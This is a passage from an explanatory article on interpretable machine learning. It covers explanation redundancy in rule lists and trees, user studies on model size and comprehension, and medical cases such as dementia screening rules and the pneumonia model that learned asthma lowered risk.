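*No silver bullet* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2023) tests a simple recipe for explaining a rule list's answers. The recipe takes all the conditions of the rule that applied and adds the first condition that failed from each earlier rule. The resulting explanation is correct but often includes unnecessary conditions. With rule lists from CN2, a well-known rule-learning program, about 50% of the conditions were unnecessary on average in the worst dataset. The matching figure for the Interpretable AI trees was about 60%. Many datasets had less redundancy, and some individual explanations had none. The figures also depend on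 the recipe. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev conjecture, but have not proved, that every recipe simple enough to follow by hand will leave some redundancy.

In theory, lists are also harder than trees for computers to analyze. In a tree, a program can find one minimal sufficient reason in a time that grows modestly with the tree's size. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, proved that the same task is computationally hard for lists. The 2023 paper adds that deciding whether any change to the input would change a list's answer is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a list. Each early rule refuses inputs that break one of the puzzle's constraints, and a later rule approves what is left, so an input can be approved only if the puzzle has a solution. A person could understand every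 rule in such a list and still not know whether the approving rule can ever apply. In a tree, it is easy to check whether the answer can change, because a path leads to every leaf that gives a different answer.

These are worst cases, and in the researchers' experiments the solver programs took a small fraction of a second to find each explanation. The results also give little direct evidence about people. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev call a model comprehensible if a person can find a minimal sufficient reason by inspecting it, and they conclude that trees and rule lists generally fail this standard. They argue that the average person could not find the reasons in their examples, but they did not test anyone. Their standard is also stricter than that of Muggleton and colleagues, which required people to apply a model correctly to new cases. A clerk could apply the five loan rules perfectly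 and still be unable to say which facts were enough for a given approval.

### A true record of the steps

A defender of trees can reply that a redundant path is still true, because the program did check all ten guarantors in that order and get those results. On this view, the path is faithful and the minimal sufficient reason is not, since no path in the tree checks the tenth guarantor alone. *No silver bullet* concedes part of this by granting that the conditions of a path always make a correct rule.

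I think a decision path correctly describes what the tree did, but a reader often wants to know what the answer depended on. Suppose a tree tests an applicant's postcode, then approves the loan based on other features that would have led to approval in any postcode. An auditor checking whether the bank uses postcodes needs the path, because the minimal sufficient reason, which includes only the features needed to guarantee the answer, would leave the postcode out. That reason is what the applicant needs to find out whether moving house would endanger the loan, since the path would suggest a risk that does not exist.

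The path is also a much narrower rule than the two-condition reason. With ten guarantors, there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible combinations of jobs and records. The 20-condition path covers only one, while the two-condition reason covers 262,144, a quarter of the total, so a reader can use the reason to predict the answer for far more applicants.

### Adding up the readings

Reading a model's paths one by one and adding up what they contain can give a misleading picture of the whole model. In the ten-guarantor tree, the bank's policy treats all ten guarantors alike, so swapping any two of them never changes the answer. But if every combination of jobs and records is equally likely, the tree checks guarantor 1 for every applicant and guarantor 10 for only 7.5% of them, since each earlier guarantor fails three times out of four. A tally of the paths that applicants follow would therefore rank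 guarantor 1 as most important. Counting questions in the tree's diagram gives the opposite ranking, because guarantor 1's job appears in one question and guarantor 10's job appears in 512. Both counts depend on the order of the questions, which we could reverse without changing any decision.

The ten-rule version does describe the whole model, because each rule is true whatever the other nine contain, all ten give the same answer, and the default covers everyone else. Other rule sets may lack these properties. *No silver bullet* points out that two rules in a rule set may apply to the same input and give different answers, and that checking for such conflicts only on the available examples can miss conflicts on other inputs. In a rule list the order settles the conflicts, but each rule after the first then has a hidden condition, that no earlier rule applied.

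Replacing every path with its minimal sufficient reasons would remove the false emphasis on guarantor 1 but would not give a short account of the whole. The ten-guarantor policy has ten minimal reasons for approval, which are the ten rules. It has 1,024 minimal reasons for refusal, one for each way of choosing one fault per guarantor. All 1,024 are correct, but someone could read a few hundred of them without noticing that they amount to a single condition, that every guarantor lacks a job or a clean record.

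## Model size as a measure of understanding: the user studies

For the ten-guarantor policy, you can tell which description is better by counting, since the rule set has 10 rules and the tree has 2,046 questions. Researchers who built trees and rule sets used such counts to measure how well people would understand a model. Later researchers ran studies with readers to test this measure, and the results depend on what the readers had to do with the model.

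### Why researchers counted parts

A learning program can calculate the size of every model it considers and search for a small one, whereas testing a model with readers is slow and can be done only once the model is finished. ICRM, a rule-learning program from 2013, is a typical example. Its designers, quoted by Fürnkranz and colleagues, wanted to maximize comprehensibility "by minimizing the number of rules and the number of conditions". In 2016, Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec proposed a method for learning rule sets that also counted how often rules overlapped.

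Smaller models often predict better, too. A program can classify 100 past loans perfectly by writing 100 rules, each describing one applicant in full, but probably none of those rules would fit the next applicant. Such a model overfits, meaning that it reproduces the accidents of its examples instead of a pattern that will hold for new cases. Tree-building programs therefore prune their trees, removing branches that improve the results on the examples only slightly.

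The minimum description length principle gives one exact way to decide how large a model should be. The program adds the number of bits needed to write down the model to the number needed to list the examples the model gets wrong, and chooses the model with the lowest total, whether or not anyone will read it. Suppose a bank has 1,000 past loans, so that pointing to one of them takes about 10 bits, and one more rule takes 15 bits to write. The program keeps the rule if it corrects three errors, which saves 30 bits, but leaves it out if it corrects only one, which saves 10.

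Researchers often justified small models with Occam's razor, the advice not to assume more things than necessary. In 1999 Pedro Domingos separated two claims in this advice. The first is that if two models make equally many errors on the training examples, the simpler one will make fewer errors on new cases. Domingos argued that this is false both in theory and in experiments. Pruning does not depend on this claim, because a pruned tree usually makes more errors on the training examples than the full tree. The second claim is about understanding. Domingos kept Occam's razor here, but as a preference for the model that people understand more easily, which need not be the shorter one. The cartoonist Randall Munroe gave an example of a very short route description that few drivers would find easy to follow. It allows every left turn except those onto prime-numbered highways or streets with a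 president's name.

Michael Pazzani complained in 2000 that there was "no study that shows that people find smaller models more comprehensible". In a 2013 position paper, Alex Freitas reviewed the many works that had defined interpretability by size. He accepted size as one criterion, pointed out several drawbacks of using it alone, and discussed alternatives that depend on what the parts of a model mean. One is monotonicity, the requirement that improving an input, such as income, should never make the decision less favourable. For example, two loan trees might each have two questions about income. One refuses applicants below 20,000, sends those between 20,000 and 40,000 to a clerk, and approves the rest. The other refuses applicants below 20,000, approves those between 20,000 and 40,000, and refuses the rest. The trees are the same size, but a banker would object to the second because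 it refuses the richest applicants. Pazzani and colleagues found in 2001 that experts were more willing to accept rules that respect such constraints.

### How quickly people can apply a model

Huysmans and colleagues were among the first to test the link between size and understanding, in 2011. They gave people several kinds of model for a credit-scoring problem, including decision tables and trees. People's answers were less accurate, slower and less confident with larger models. The researchers concluded that smaller models tend to be more interpretable and that a model stops being useful in practice beyond some level of complexity. People were also more accurate with tables than with the other forms, and the link with size was weaker in parts of the study. Fürnkranz and colleagues add that the study does not report whether the participants knew anything about the subject, so a lack of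 knowledge may have made large models harder to understand.

Piltaver and colleagues ran a similar study on decision trees in 2016. They timed people as they used trees with different structures to classify a case, explain a classification, validate the tree or discover something from it. They too found a clear relationship between a tree's complexity and how well people used it.

Neither result shows which kind of size matters most. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, varied several kinds separately. Their participants used rule sets that supposedly described the food preferences of aliens or the medicines that suited them, subjects on which nobody has prior knowledge. A rule might recommend spices, or vegetables with grains, for an alien that was calm, or nodding in sunny weather. A list beside the rules told participants which foods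 counted as grains, for example. Each participant answered three kinds of question:

- simulation, in which they worked out what the rules recommended for a given alien
- verification, in which they checked whether a suggested meal or medicine agreed with the rules
- counterfactual, in which they decided whether the suggestion would become right or wrong if one fact about the alien changed, for instance from hoarse to anxious

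Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy first and speed second. This table gives their estimates of how much time each kind of complexity added to a correct answer, with one figure for food and one for medicine:

| What increased | Range tested | Extra time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 2 to 10 | 1.0 and 1.2 seconds |
| Terms in a rule's recommendation | 2 or 5 | 1.6 and 2.4 seconds |
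| New concepts that the rules used | 1 to 5 | 5.9 and 6.0 seconds |
| Times the alien's facts appeared in the rules | 2 to 5 | 0.9 and 1.9 seconds |

The estimates for repeated facts are too small and uncertain to distinguish from zero. One new concept took participants about as long as five extra rules. A plain count of rules is therefore a rough guide at best, because it treats a rule that introduces a concept like any other. The results also suggest that researchers who tried to keep rules from overlapping were working on the kind of complexity that slows readers least.

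Accuracy barely depended on model size. Lage and colleagues think participants avoided mistakes by taking longer, as the instructions encouraged them to. The kind of question mattered much more. In the experiment on the number of rules, the odds of answering a counterfactual question correctly were less than a quarter of the odds for a simulation question. Participants also took 14 to 21 seconds longer on counterfactual questions, whereas going from 2 rules to 10 added only 8 or 9 seconds. A counterfactual question asks what the answer depends on, and earlier examples showed that this is hard to read off a path or a rule.

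The article is inconsistent about which subject produced which result. In its text, the number of rules had a statistically significant effect on time only for food, but in its table, only for medicine. The same reversal occurs in three other places, so somebody probably swapped the two labels. The estimates point the same way for both subjects, so the ranking of the kinds of complexity does not depend on the labels.

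Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online but analysed only 367, mainly because the others failed practice questions. Some of those excluded were probably rushing to get paid. But the rule sets had at most ten rules (plus definitions in some versions), so the exclusions may also mean that many people cannot apply even a small rule set without training. The remaining participants could see the rules while they answered, so their results concern simulatability, in Lipton's sense, more than the comprehensibility that Muggleton and colleagues measured after taking the model away.

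### New concepts and their names

Shapiro had divided his chess problem into named sub-problems because he believed this made the trees understandable. A psychological argument supports him. George Miller proposed in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in working memory, but an item can itself be complex. For example, the letters CIAFBINSA are hard to remember until a reader recognizes CIA, FBI and NSA.

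Lage and colleagues expected people to work faster when a rule set named a recurring combination of conditions. For instance, instead of writing "calm or nodding" in two rules, the rule set could define a word for it on an extra line and use that word in both. But participants were faster without the new word, by about 8 seconds on one topic and 13 on the other. The extra lines may have made the rules harder to scan, or people may prefer working through one long line to two short ones.

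This does not refute Shapiro, because his questions came from the vocabulary of chess players, while the alien concepts were new to every reader and each appeared only twice in the rules. Lage and colleagues suggest testing whether familiar or frequently used concepts would do better. Their technical report, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), also explains that participants had to work through every concept to reach the right answer, so more concepts always meant more steps. A player who uses Shapiro's top tree can often stop after one or two questions.

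In a 2017 study that Fürnkranz and colleagues describe, Schmid and colleagues tested whether meaningful names help people use logical definitions. Participants answered questions about a family tree using short definitions of relations such as grandfather and ancestor. Some saw meaningful names for the relations and others saw meaningless ones. Meaningful names did not consistently make people faster, and neither did encouraging them to think up names themselves. The results partly supported the idea that definitions are easier to use when intermediate concepts make them shorter.

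Fürnkranz and colleagues show that intermediate concepts can make a model much shorter. Their example is a function that depends on whether an odd or an even number of its five inputs is true. A plain rule set needs 16 rules with five conditions each. With three intermediate concepts, which record whether an odd or an even number of the last two, three and four inputs is true, eight rules with two conditions each are enough. For ten inputs, the plain rule set would need 512 rules and the structured one 18. Fürnkranz and colleagues consider the structured version much easier to understand but know of no psychological work that supports this. A reader who applies it has to work out each concept in turn and remember the result, and the alien experiment suggests that such steps are slow.

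### Which rules people find convincing

In 2011, Allahyari and Lavesson asked 100 students which of two models they found easier to understand. The models were trees and rules that various programs had learned from two public datasets, one about labour contracts and one about prescribing contact lenses. The students preferred larger models for the labour data and smaller ones for the lens data. Allahyari and Lavesson had assumed that students would know something about labour but little about lenses, and they explained the difference this way. A longer model may help readers in a familiar field by showing more steps and relevant facts, but may only give them more to puzzle over in an unfamiliar one. Because the study collected opinions, it did not establish whether the students could use the larger models better.

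Fürnkranz and colleagues asked instead whether people find longer rules more plausible. They recruited participants in the United States, Britain and Canada through a crowdsourcing website and paid them 7 cents per judgment. Each participant saw two rules that reached the same conclusion and covered similar numbers of examples, and rated which they preferred, and how strongly, on a five-step scale. In one pair, the long rule classified a mushroom as edible if it had broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, one ring and a brown spore print, while the short rule required only that it smell of anise. The researchers chose topics on which ordinary people could understand a rule but not reliably judge whether it was true, so that participants would have to rely on common sense.

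The first experiment collected 1,002 judgments on 158 pairs of rules from 258 people. Fürnkranz and colleagues related the judgments to rule length using Kendall's τ, which compares judgments two at a time. τ is the share of comparisons in which the judgment about the pair with the bigger difference in length leans further towards the longer rule, minus the share in which it leans less far towards it. If there were no ties, a τ of 0.37 would mean shares of about 68% and 32%.

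| Subject | Rule pairs | Judgments | τ between length and plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonous and edible mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 |
| Quality of living in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 |
| Traffic accidents by country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 |

Only the values for mushrooms and cities differ from zero by more than chance would explain. People did not clearly prefer shorter rules in any subject. The mushroom result is the strongest but has the narrowest basis, because all 250 judgments came from 84 people and covered the same ten pairs. Judgments by the same person or on the same pair are likely to be similar, so the results are less certain than the number of judgments suggests.

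### Two lists of mushroom rules

The mushroom data come from a field guide and cover 8,124 specimens. Fürnkranz and colleagues print two rule lists for recognizing the poisonous ones. The same method learned both lists, but with opposite preferences for which conditions to add. An ordinary rule learner adds whichever condition removes the edible specimens fastest, so it can stop at "foul odour", which no edible specimen has. The inverted version favours conditions that keep as many poisonous specimens as possible and removes the edible ones more gradually, so it ends up with more conditions. The numbers show how many poisonous specimens each rule covers.

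| Ordinary method | Covers | Inverted method | Covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foul odour | 2,160 | White veil, gills close together, no bruises, one ring, stalk silky above the ring | 2,192 |
| Buff gills | 1,152 | White veil, gills close together, narrow gills, population "several", tapering stalk | 864 |
| Pungent odour | 256 | Stalk white above the ring, stalk white below it, pendant ring, one ring, smooth cap, bulbous root, gills close together | 336 |
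| Creosote odour | 192 | Stalk smooth above the ring, stalk smooth below it, pendant ring, enlarging stalk, white veil, narrow gills, no bruises | 264 |
| Green spore print | 72 | Enlarging stalk, bulbous root, stalk white below the ring, one ring | 144 |
| Stalk cinnamon below the ring | 36 | Enlarging stalk, gills close together, white veil, broad gills, green spore print | 72 |
| Stalk scaly below the ring | 24 | Stalk scaly below the ring, club-shaped root | 44 |
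| Grooved cap | 4 | | |
| Conical cap | 1 | | |
| Stalk brown below the ring and silky above it | 16 | | |
| Grows among leaves, stalk white below the ring | 3 | | |

Both lists cover 3,916 poisonous specimens and no edible ones, so they are equally accurate on these data. The inverted list has fewer rules than the ordinary list (7 versus 11) but more conditions (35 versus 13), so a program that minimized rules would choose a different list from one that minimized conditions.

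Fürnkranz and colleagues find the longer rules more convincing, because the short ones often rest on a single sign. They connect this with a distinction Michalski made in 1983. A discriminative rule gives just enough to separate one class from the others, as when we recognize an elephant by its trunk. A characteristic rule lists what the members of a class have in common, so it adds the size, the grey skin, the tusks and the big ears. A mushroom picker who needs a quick decision is better served by the smell, but the long rules teach more about what poisonous mushrooms look like. The participants compared single rules, so the experiment does not show which complete list of rules people would prefer.

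### Why longer rules appealed

Fürnkranz and colleagues suspected that some participants had misread "and". In everyday language the word can combine groups, as when someone invites "friends and colleagues" to a party and not every guest is both. A reader who takes a rule's conditions this way will think that each extra condition makes the rule cover more cases, when it actually covers fewer.

A second experiment tested this by adding questions at the start that people could pass only if they noticed that one rule contained conditions that could never hold together. For cities, τ fell from 0.20 to −0.03, and the preference for longer rules vanished. For mushrooms, τ fell only from 0.37 to 0.28, still clearly above zero. Misreading "and" therefore seems to explain the preference in the city task but not all of it in the mushroom task. The share of people who failed the entry test also rose,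 from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms, so part of the drop in τ may come from a more careful group of participants.

The other explanation that Fürnkranz and colleagues consider comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In a 1983 experiment, they described a woman called Linda who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. Eighty-five percent of participants thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. People seem to judge a description by how well it fits their picture of Linda.

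Preferring longer rules isn't necessarily the same mistake as in the Linda problem. Adding a fact about Linda makes the claim stronger, but adding a condition to a rule makes its claim weaker. If all foul-smelling mushrooms are poisonous, then all foul-smelling mushrooms with white veils are poisonous too, so a reader who finds the longer rule easier to believe may be reasoning well. In many of the experiment's pairs, such as the one with anise, the long rule did not contain the short one's condition, so we can't use this argument to decide which rule deserved more belief.

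In further experiments, separate groups of participants rated how relevant each condition seemed. The τ between a rule's plausibility and the relevance of its most relevant condition was 0.31 for cities and 0.27 for mushrooms, although for mushrooms the average relevance of a rule's properties was slightly negatively correlated with plausibility (−0.11). One condition that looks relevant may therefore be enough to make a whole rule convincing, and a longer rule has more chances of containing one. In an earlier study, Paulheim found that people trusted rules more if the conditions belonged together. For example, people accepted a rule that predicted a high quality of living from a city's title as European capital of culture more readily when its other condition was the number of book publishers than when it was the number of airlines founded there.

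For 32 pairs of film rules, Fürnkranz and colleagues also showed participants how many films each rule covered and how often it was right. Participants favoured rules with a higher percentage of correct predictions (τ = 0.24) but gave no weight to the number of films (τ = −0.08). Ignoring the number of films is a mistake, because percentages based on few films are less reliable. One rule predicted that English-language films have bad ratings, and it was right for 518 of 995 films, or 52%. Another rule also required that the film came out in 2010, and it was right for 29 of 55, or 53%. Chance could easily move the 53% by 7 points, but the 52% by less than 2. Long rules tend to have high percentages on few cases, so printing these statistics next to the rules may lead readers to prefer long rules because of unreliable percentages.

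### Catching a model's mistakes

Many researchers want readable models so that people can overrule them when they are wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether readable models help people do this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018; final version 2021), which reports experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that added up weighted facts about each apartment. Some were given a model that used two facts, the floor area and the number of bathrooms, and others were given one that used eight. In each group, half the participants could see the weights (the "clear" version) and half could not (the "black-box" version). Every participant saw all eight facts about each apartment, and the researchers adjusted the models to predict the same price for every apartment in the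 test, so any difference between the groups had to come from how the model looked.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, 252 of whom had no model. After practising on ten apartments, they went through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw the prediction and then gave their own estimate. The last two apartments were unusual, and one had three bathrooms in 726 square feet. A model that adds a fixed amount per bathroom greatly overprices such an apartment, and someone who looked at the floor plan could correct the error.

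The people who saw the clear model with two facts were best at guessing its predictions, which is consistent with the idea that small models are easier to simulate. They did not follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, though most would have gained by doing so because participants' own estimates were generally less accurate than the model's. On the unusual apartments, people corrected the model less if they had seen its weights, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

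Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues then ran three more experiments to find out why. The second used lower prices, typical of the whole country, and produced very similar results. In the third, participants gave their own estimate before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of the clear model disappeared. In the fourth, some participants also saw a message that pointed out the unusual apartments. Participants again did worse with the clear model, but only when they had not seen the message.

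The researchers think that people who were busy with the weights failed to notice the odd apartment. When guessing the model's prediction, people may also have stuck too closely to the number they had just worked out. The pattern across the four experiments fits this explanation, but nobody recorded what participants were attending to. A later analysis of the first two experiments adds some support. People who saw all eight weights were worse at guessing the model's predictions than everyone else, including those who saw no weights. The model was decomposable, since each weight had a plain meaning such as the dollars added per bathroom, but showing people its parts still made its predictions harder to guess.

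### What a count can predict

People usually find larger models harder to apply. In separate studies, Huysmans, Piltaver and Lage and their colleagues all found that more complex models slowed people down, and in the apartment study people found two facts easier to work with than eight. Counting a model's parts is therefore useful for choosing between models of the same type, provided that the count covers the parts that take people time. In the alien experiments, new concepts added much more time than rules or repeated conditions did.

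Whether people accept a model is a separate question from whether they understand it. Students wanted more detail on a familiar subject and less on an unfamiliar one, and some of the crowdsourced participants found long rules more convincing for reasons that had little to do with accuracy. Doctors have also rejected rules for being too short. As Lage and colleagues recount, Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan found in 2015 that very detailed explanations from medical decision-support systems increased trust but also led people to rely on the systems too much. With short explanations or none, people relied on the systems less but also trusted them less.

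Researchers disagree most about how to test whether people can find faults. Lage and colleagues found the same ranking of complexity for all three of their questions, and suggest that future studies could use only simulation, the cheapest to run. But all three questions asked what the rules implied, and because the scenarios were about aliens, participants had no outside facts that could show a recommendation to be wrong. Lage and colleagues leave error-finding to future work. In the apartment study, a researcher who tested only simulation would have chosen the version that people could simulate best, which was among those that made them worse at catching a bad price.

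This also limits what researchers can conclude from the low counts they now report for neural networks, such as the number of active features in a sparse autoencoder or of connections in a circuit. These counts may well predict how long an explanation takes to read. In the apartment study, though, people caught more errors when they saw a message about two unusual apartments, with the model's size unchanged.

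## Medical rules that doctors accepted or rejected

Most readers in the user studies were students or people recruited online, and several studies covered topics they knew little about. Doctors know the subject of medical rules well, so some researchers who learned rules from patient records asked doctors to judge them. Three medical projects let us check how much we can learn about a rule from a doctor's approval or objection.

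### A list of evidence instead of a path

Igor Kononenko, a computer scientist at the University of Ljubljana, worked on Assistant, a program descended from ID3 that builds decision trees, and applied it to hospital records. In 1993 he compared Assistant with a simpler method on four diagnostic problems. He noted that such programs had succeeded on diagnostic problems but that few doctors had adopted them.

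Pruning was part of the trouble because it left only a few, highly informative facts on each path. Kononenko recounts in *Machine Learning for Medical Diagnosis* that physicians often felt such a tree described the diagnoses very poorly. They wanted to know how the rest of the patient's record bore on the diagnosis, not only which facts determined the tree's answer, so their complaint need not conflict with the earlier finding that many paths contain unnecessary conditions.

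The simpler method, the naive Bayesian classifier, uses every recorded fact. For each fact, the program finds how common a diagnosis was among past patients who shared the fact, and divides this by how common it was among all past patients. A result above 1 is evidence for the diagnosis, and a result below 1 is evidence against it. The score of diagnosis C for a patient with facts V1 to Vn is:

P(C) × [P(C|V1) / P(C)] × ... × [P(C|Vn) / P(C)]

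Here P(C) is the share of all past patients who had the diagnosis, and P(C|V1) is the share among those with fact V1. The program then takes the base-2 logarithm of each ratio, which turns the multiplication into a sum, so each fact adds or subtracts some number of bits.

Suppose half of a hospital's past hip-fracture patients recovered without complications, and the hospital has recorded three facts about a new patient:

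| Fact | Past patients with this fact who had no complications | Bits for "no complications" | Bits for "complications" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walked unaided before the injury | 80% | +0.68 | −1.32 |
| Broke the hip in a simple fall | 60% | +0.26 | −0.32 |
| Has another serious illness | 25% | −1.00 | +0.58 |
| Total | | −0.06 | −1.06 |

The totals differ by one bit, and the two outcomes were equally common to begin with, so the program gives recovery without complications a probability of two-thirds, twice that of complications. A doctor who reads the list can see that the other illness was the only evidence against a smooth recovery.

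The method is "naive" because it treats the facts as independent among patients with the same diagnosis. If the records list both "uses a walking frame" and "cannot walk unaided", the program counts nearly the same evidence twice. A semi-naive version looks for such pairs and gives each a single joint entry. The naive method also misses facts that matter only in combination, as Kononenko (1993) explains in *Successive Naive Bayesian Classifier*. If men recover only with a certain drug, women recover only without it, and half of each sex take it, then sex and drug each contribute zero bits, although together they determine the outcome.

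Kononenko prints a real list for a hip-fracture patient whom the program correctly expected to recover without complications. It has fifteen entries, which add up to 2.01 bits for the prediction and 1.03 against. These are six of the largest:

| Fact | Bits for "no complications" |
|---|---|
| Joint replacement together with anticoagulant drugs | +0.63 |
| State of health before the injury: "other" | +0.52 |
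| Operation more than ten days after the injury | +0.42 |
| Preventive antibiotics | −0.32 |
| Fracture of type III on the Garden scale | −0.30 |
| Female | −0.19 |

Physicians rated explanations that added up the evidence for and against a diagnosis "very good", and those from Assistant's trees "good". They felt that the classifier that gave the first kind worked much as they did.

A doctor who approves of this reasoning could still misread the list's entries as advice to wait ten days before operating and to withhold antibiotics. Surgeons may give preventive antibiotics mainly to patients who already seem likely to develop complications, and patients who wait ten days may differ from the others in ways the list leaves out. The bits reflect how often an outcome accompanied a fact in past records, which may have little to do with the treatment's effect.

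The classifier also predicted well. Kononenko, in *Semi-Naive Bayesian Classifier*, gives these shares of correct answers, where the physicians' figure is the average of four specialists in each field:

| | Site of original tumour | Return of breast cancer | Thyroid disease | Rheumatic disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always giving the commonest answer | 25% | 80% | 56% | 66% |
| Physicians | 42% | 64% | 64% | 56% |
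| Assistant's trees | 44% | 77% | 73% | 61% |
| Naive Bayes | 51% | 79% | 70% | 67% |

Naive Bayes beat the trees on three of the four problems. But on breast cancer, giving every patient the same answer would have beaten both the programs and the physicians, so Kononenko also used a score that accounts for how common each answer is. By that score, naive Bayes still beat the trees on the same three problems, and it beat the physicians on all four.

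The evidence that doctors preferred the lists is weaker. Kononenko describes long discussions with physicians and thanks three specialists at the university hospital for assessing the explanations. These specialists had also provided and interpreted the data, so they had a stake in the project. Their opinion shows that the lists resembled their own reasoning. Testing whether the lists helped doctors would have required showing them some wrong predictions and counting how many they caught with a list and how many with a path.

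### When a wrong answer counts as a good sign

Some medical rules put doctors off because they pointed in the wrong direction. Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997), in *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, studied screening for the early signs of dementia. Their records came from a research consortium on Alzheimer's disease and held each patient's answers to two short memory and orientation tests, along with age, sex and years of education. Doctors normally add up a patient's mistakes and compare the total with a threshold. A rule-learning program called FOCL produced this rule list instead:

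1. If the patient has more than 5 years of education, does not know the date and does not know the name of a nearby street, the patient is normal.
2. Otherwise, if the patient needed more than 2 repetitions to recite an address correctly and is over 86, the patient is normal.
3. Otherwise, if the patient has more than 9 years of education and made fewer than 2 mistakes in recalling the address, the patient is normal.
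4. Otherwise, the patient is impaired.

The first two rules treat mistakes and old age as signs of health. Pazzani and colleagues give two reasons why a learning program does this. By the time it chooses the last conditions of a rule, few patients are left to learn from, so a lucky guess or a misdiagnosis can make a useless condition look informative. Several conditions may also be about equally informative, and the program picks one regardless of whether it makes medical sense. There are often many models to choose from. In a 1994 experiment, Murphy and Pazzani found over 25,000 decision trees that agreed with the same 20 examples.

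To address this, the researchers built monotonicity constraints into FOCL. A user declares, for instance, that more mistakes can only raise the likelihood of impairment, and the program ignores any condition that implies the opposite. The researchers also declared that the likelihood rises with age and falls with education. They compared the versions of FOCL over 50 random splits of the data, each time learning from 210 patients and testing on 105 others. For comparison, C4.5's trees were right on 86.7% of patients.

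| Version of FOCL | Accuracy | Conditions per list | Conditions pointing the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without constraints | 90.6% | 4.65 | 2.13 |
| With constraints | 90.7% | 4.30 | 0 |

The constraints did not reduce accuracy, even though almost half the conditions in the ordinary lists had violated them. Pazzani and colleagues then reversed every constraint, so that greater age, for example, had to count as a sign of health. Accuracy fell by a statistically significant amount, to 88.1%, but the rules learned this way were still more accurate than C4.5's trees. High accuracy on new patients was therefore poor evidence that a rule made medical sense.

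Two neurologists then rated 16 lists learned with constraints and 16 learned without them, in random order. They scored from 0 to 10 how willing they would be to follow each list in screening patients.

| | Average rating without constraints | Average rating with constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Neurologist 1, who had worked with the project for a year | 3.25 | 5.56 |
| Neurologist 2, who did not know its aims | 0.25 | 2.38 |

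Both neurologists clearly preferred the constrained lists. Their ratings depended more on the number of violations than on the number of conditions. The strength of the correlation between rating and violations was 0.43 for the first neurologist and 0.62 for the second, compared with 0.21 and 0.02 for the number of conditions. All the lists were short, so the study provides little evidence of how the neurologists would have judged long ones. The independent neurologist remained reluctant to use even the constrained lists, giving them an average of 2.38 out of 10.

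That reluctance may have been sound. Pazzani and colleagues print this example of a list that obeys the constraints:

1. If the patient has more than 5 years of education and made fewer than 2 mistakes in recalling the address, the patient is normal.
2. Otherwise, if the patient has more than 11 years of education and made fewer than 2 errors in saying the months backwards, the patient is normal.
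3. Otherwise, if the patient has more than 17 years of education, the patient is normal.
4. Otherwise, the patient is impaired.

Every condition points in the right direction, but a patient with more than 17 years of education reaches the third rule only after making at least two errors on each task. The list therefore calls every highly educated patient normal, including those who did badly on both tasks. This is another of the hidden conditions that make rule lists hard to read, and a constraint on the direction of each condition cannot detect it.

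The same three researchers repeated the comparison in 2001 on two data sets, one on dementia and the other on the risk of what they called mental retardation. *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* reports that the constrained rules were at least as accurate as the others and that experts were, on average, more willing to use them.

### The rule that asthma lowers the risk of death

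The odd conditions in the dementia study were probably accidents of the data, but the odd rule in a pneumonia project of the mid-1990s was true. About one in ten pneumonia patients dies, and the project aimed to predict which patients were at high risk so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home with antibiotics. Caruana (2017) recounts in *Transparent ML* that the researchers compared many methods, including rule learning, neural networks and logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts and converts the total into a probability.

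The neural networks did best. Verma and Gill (2021), summarizing the case, give an AUC of 0.86 for the neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing would score 0.5.

The rule learner found that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so they had often treated these patients in intensive care. People with asthma also tended to seek help sooner. The care worked so well that, in the records, they died less often than other patients.

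A made-up example shows why the rule was dangerous. A hospital treats 1,000 pneumonia patients and sends all 100 who have asthma to intensive care, where 5 of them die. Of the other 900 patients, 95 die. The death rate is 5% with asthma and 10.6% without, so an accurate program will learn that asthma lowers the risk. Suppose 20 of the 100 would have died at home. If the hospital followed the program's prediction and sent all 100 home, 15 more patients would die. Testing the program on more patients from the same hospital would not expose the problem, because doctors gave those with asthma the same extra care.

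The network had learned from the same records, so the researchers had reason to think it contained the same pattern. The asthma pattern alone need not have ruled out the network. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but the researchers could set its single asthma weight to zero or make it positive. Caruana, Koch and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the greater worry was patterns nobody had seen. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, and the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. Nobody could read the network to check, so the project used logistic regression despite its lower score.

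Part of the network's lead in score may also have been useless for deciding on treatment. The score measures how well a model predicts who survived under the care they received, and a model gets part of its score by learning which patients doctors already look after well.

The readable rules did not reveal every such pattern. Years later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a more flexible model to pneumonia data. It draws a separate curve for the effect of each fact and adds up the results, so a person can inspect every curve. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an account by the researchers, reports that a history of chest pain or heart disease also lowered the predicted risk, presumably because these patients, too, got to care faster and received more treatment. The researchers believe that the network of the 1990s had also learned this, but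 they had not known because the rule learner produced no rule about either condition. If they are right, correcting only the network's treatment of asthma would not have made it safe.

### What a doctor's judgement measures

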